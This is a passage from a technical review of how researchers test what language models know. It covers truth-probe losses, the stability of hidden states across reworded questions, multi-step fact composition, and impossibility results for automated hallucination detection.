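Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of truth that the probe gives to the two statements. The first term pushes them to add up to one, and the second pushes them towards zero and one. But a probe can satisfy both terms without detecting truth. If it gives 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it, the loss is only 0.0001. The probes in the experiment learned almost exactly this rule at one layer, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57% at all the layers tested.

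Use is the hardest standard to test. A researcher could take the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry", push it towards "false", and then ask the model what to carry in the rain. If the model recommended a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence that it relied on the belief. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested a simpler version by altering a supposed truth direction and checking whether this changed the model's answer about whether a statement was true. Nobody has comprehensive tests of this kind for a wide range of tasks.

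Even a signal that met all four standards would not show where a belief came from. It could show that the model believes Lindgren was born in Sweden, but the model might have formed that belief from her surname.

### Does a missing signal show ignorance?

When a search finds no sign of a fact inside a model, the method may have missed it. The label-free probes did little better than chance on LLaMA 30B, although probes trained with labels found a strong signal in the same layers. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared several detectors that read hidden states and found five near chance on every data set. Two others consistently beat chance, with an average AUROC of about 0.88 on one of the data sets. A researcher who had tried only one of the five could have wrongly concluded that the hidden states contained no useful information.

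A probe can also miss a fact because it is applied to the wrong layer or token, or because it is too simple to decode the form in which the model stores the fact. A probe with only two categories must classify every statement as true or false, including those about which the model has learned nothing. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) presents a probe with more than two categories.

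Behavioural tests have a similar limit. *SIFT* (2026) proves that a detector can't tell apart two mechanisms that respond identically to every test it can run, however much data it collects. If recall and a surname heuristic both give "Sweden" for every phrasing, more phrasings of the same kind won't show which one produced the answer. Looking inside the model might, but the researcher would then depend on the assumptions behind that method.

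Gekhman and colleagues found cases where a probe could detect knowledge that didn't show in the model's output, so a wrong answer is also weak evidence of ignorance. A failed search would be more informative if the researcher first showed that the method could find similar facts the model had definitely learned, such as facts planted in its training data. If the method found most of the planted facts but not the one in question, that would be some evidence that the model lacked it.

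### Does one right answer show stable knowledge?

A model may answer a question correctly and then fail when someone changes its wording or language. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested whether such failures coincide with a change in the hidden states behind the answer. They used 16 models from the Qwen, OLMo, Gemma and Llama families and 4,411 facts and mathematical problems. The 76,766 variants of the questions changed the phrasing, format, surrounding text or language but not the answer.

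For each item, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded the hidden state just before the model began its answer, and averaged it over all variants of the same kind, such as all translations.
2. They removed the shift that this kind of change caused in all items. A change of language, for example, moves the hidden states for every question in a similar way.
3. They measured how far the corrected state still was from the state for the original question, and divided this by the typical distance between two different items of the same type.

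If d is the result, averaged over the later layers, then:

stability = 1 / (1 + d)

A stability of 0.5 means that changing the question moved the state as far as the typical distance between two different items. In nine of the 16 models, the average stability for factual questions was below 0.5.

For items that a model had answered correctly in their original form, stability helped predict whether it would also answer new variants correctly. The researchers measured stability on some kinds of variant and tested accuracy on a kind they had left out. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the new variants was 83.8% for high-stability items and 66.3% for low-stability ones. One model correctly placed Acolman in Mexico at first but placed it in Pakistan when given a variant.

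Larger models were not always more stable. The Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters had higher average accuracy than the one with 14 billion (81.1% versus 78.4%) but lower stability (0.480 versus 0.545). In the Llama family, however, stability on factual questions rose steadily with size.

To test whether these states affect the answer, Shi and colleagues replaced the hidden state for a variant with the one for the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer at a rate of 0.87, compared with 0.07 when they used the state for a different item of the same type. Slightly before the middle of the model, the rates were 0.38 and 0.36, so anyone searching there would have found almost nothing specific to the item.

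However, the model settles on its next word in the final layers, so the replacement may have transferred the chosen answer rather than the stored fact behind it. Stability also did little to improve predictions of which answers would change. Adding the leftover shift to a classifier that already used the model, the type of fact and the kind of variant raised its AUROC by only 0.012.

A stable hidden state is thus modest evidence that an answer will hold up, but not that the model recalled it, since a heuristic can be stable too. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) instead uses a model's answers about neighbouring facts to estimate whether a belief is part of a wider structure. That is closer to the true-belief definition, which also requires a model to get the consequences of a fact right.

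### Answers composed from several facts

Models reach some right answers through intermediate steps, rather than recalling them whole or inventing them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and their attribution graph contained an intermediate step that represented "Texas". They could also replace "Texas" with "California" at this step, which should produce "Sacramento" if Claude works out the answer this way.

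Claude could name the capital of the state containing Dallas by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It may never have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Even if a search of the training data found no document that states the whole answer, the answer would not be a guess. By the justification definition, it might have a better claim to be knowledge than a memorised sentence, since it follows from two established facts. Ruis and colleagues found something similar for arithmetic, where the documents that influenced an answer rarely contained it.

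Models often fail at this kind of composition even when they have learned the necessary facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step questions. The models answered 119 of the 120 single-fact questions correctly, but each solved only 11 or 12 of the two-step questions when first asked. In a typical error, a model stopped halfway and gave "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

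Larger models have the same difficulty when they can't write out their reasoning. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families knew every fact they needed, but they combined two remembered facts correctly only 37% to 64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts, they combined up to three correctly at least 94% of the time. A wrong answer to a question that requires combining remembered facts is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks them.

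A right answer does not prove composition either. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so a model could go directly from one to the other. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that models often take such shortcuts, and that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed them. Finding the intermediate step is better evidence of composition, especially if changing it changes the answer as predicted.

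### When is detection possible in principle?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether any detector, however powerful, could tell if a model hallucinates. They treat the facts as a set K of true statements, which the detector has to work out from examples. K is one of a possibly infinite list of possible worlds, L₁, L₂, and so on. The model hallucinates if G, the set of everything it can produce, contains any statement outside K.

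The detector receives the true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. After each one, it must output a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It can check whether a statement belongs to any of the possible worlds and whether the model can produce it. The detector succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its later verdicts are right.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can tell from examples whether a model hallucinates if and only if the true world can be identified from the same examples. Research going back to Gold in 1967 shows that identifying the true world is impossible for most interesting collections of worlds. A simple case with statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on shows why. In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on. In one additional world, every statement is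 true. The model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in all the worlds except that one.

An adversary can now show the detector statement 1 again and again. World 1 might be the real one, so the detector must eventually say that the model hallucinates. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats the first two until the detector says so again, then adds statement 3, and continues in this way forever. Every statement eventually appears, so the real world is the one in which they are all true. The model never hallucinated, but the detector has been wrong infinitely many times. (The paper's own example of an impossible case, the multiples of each whole number, is in fact solvable, because the smallest number shown so far eventually reveals which set is the real one.)

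Labelled false statements remove the difficulty. If the detector eventually receives every statement, correctly labelled true or false, it can report a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement that is labelled false and that the model can produce. It will find one after a finite number of steps if any exists, and otherwise it will never report a hallucination. This rule works for any countable list of possible worlds.

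### What the theorem does not imply

The impossibility result does not rule out effective probes. It concerns detectors that learn only from true statements, whereas most of the probes discussed here also learned from labelled errors. It also requires success in every possible case, but a detector that fails in some could still be useful. The detector in the theorem has access only to what the model can produce, so the result does not cover information in the hidden states.

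The positive result guarantees just as little. It sets no limit on how long the detector may have to wait or how much computation it may use, and nothing indicates when its verdicts have become reliable. The detector doesn't learn to recognise new falsehoods, because it waits until someone has labelled the relevant statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector would need and whether it could work with wrong labels. Both questions matter in practice, since Obeso and colleagues' labels for invented names contained many mistakes.

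Another limitation is that the theorem concerns whether a model ever produces a falsehood, which current models already do. Users want to know whether a particular answer is false, but the theorem does not include prompts or cover single answers. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector could identify when the share of false statements exceeds a chosen limit, which would be closer to what users need.

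Labelled errors have not been enough to make detectors reliable on new data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that a leading detector did no better than chance on one data set when researchers had chosen its settings on another. The leading methods also had no clear advantage over simple linear probes, and the paper suggests that the detectors had learned cues specific to each data set.
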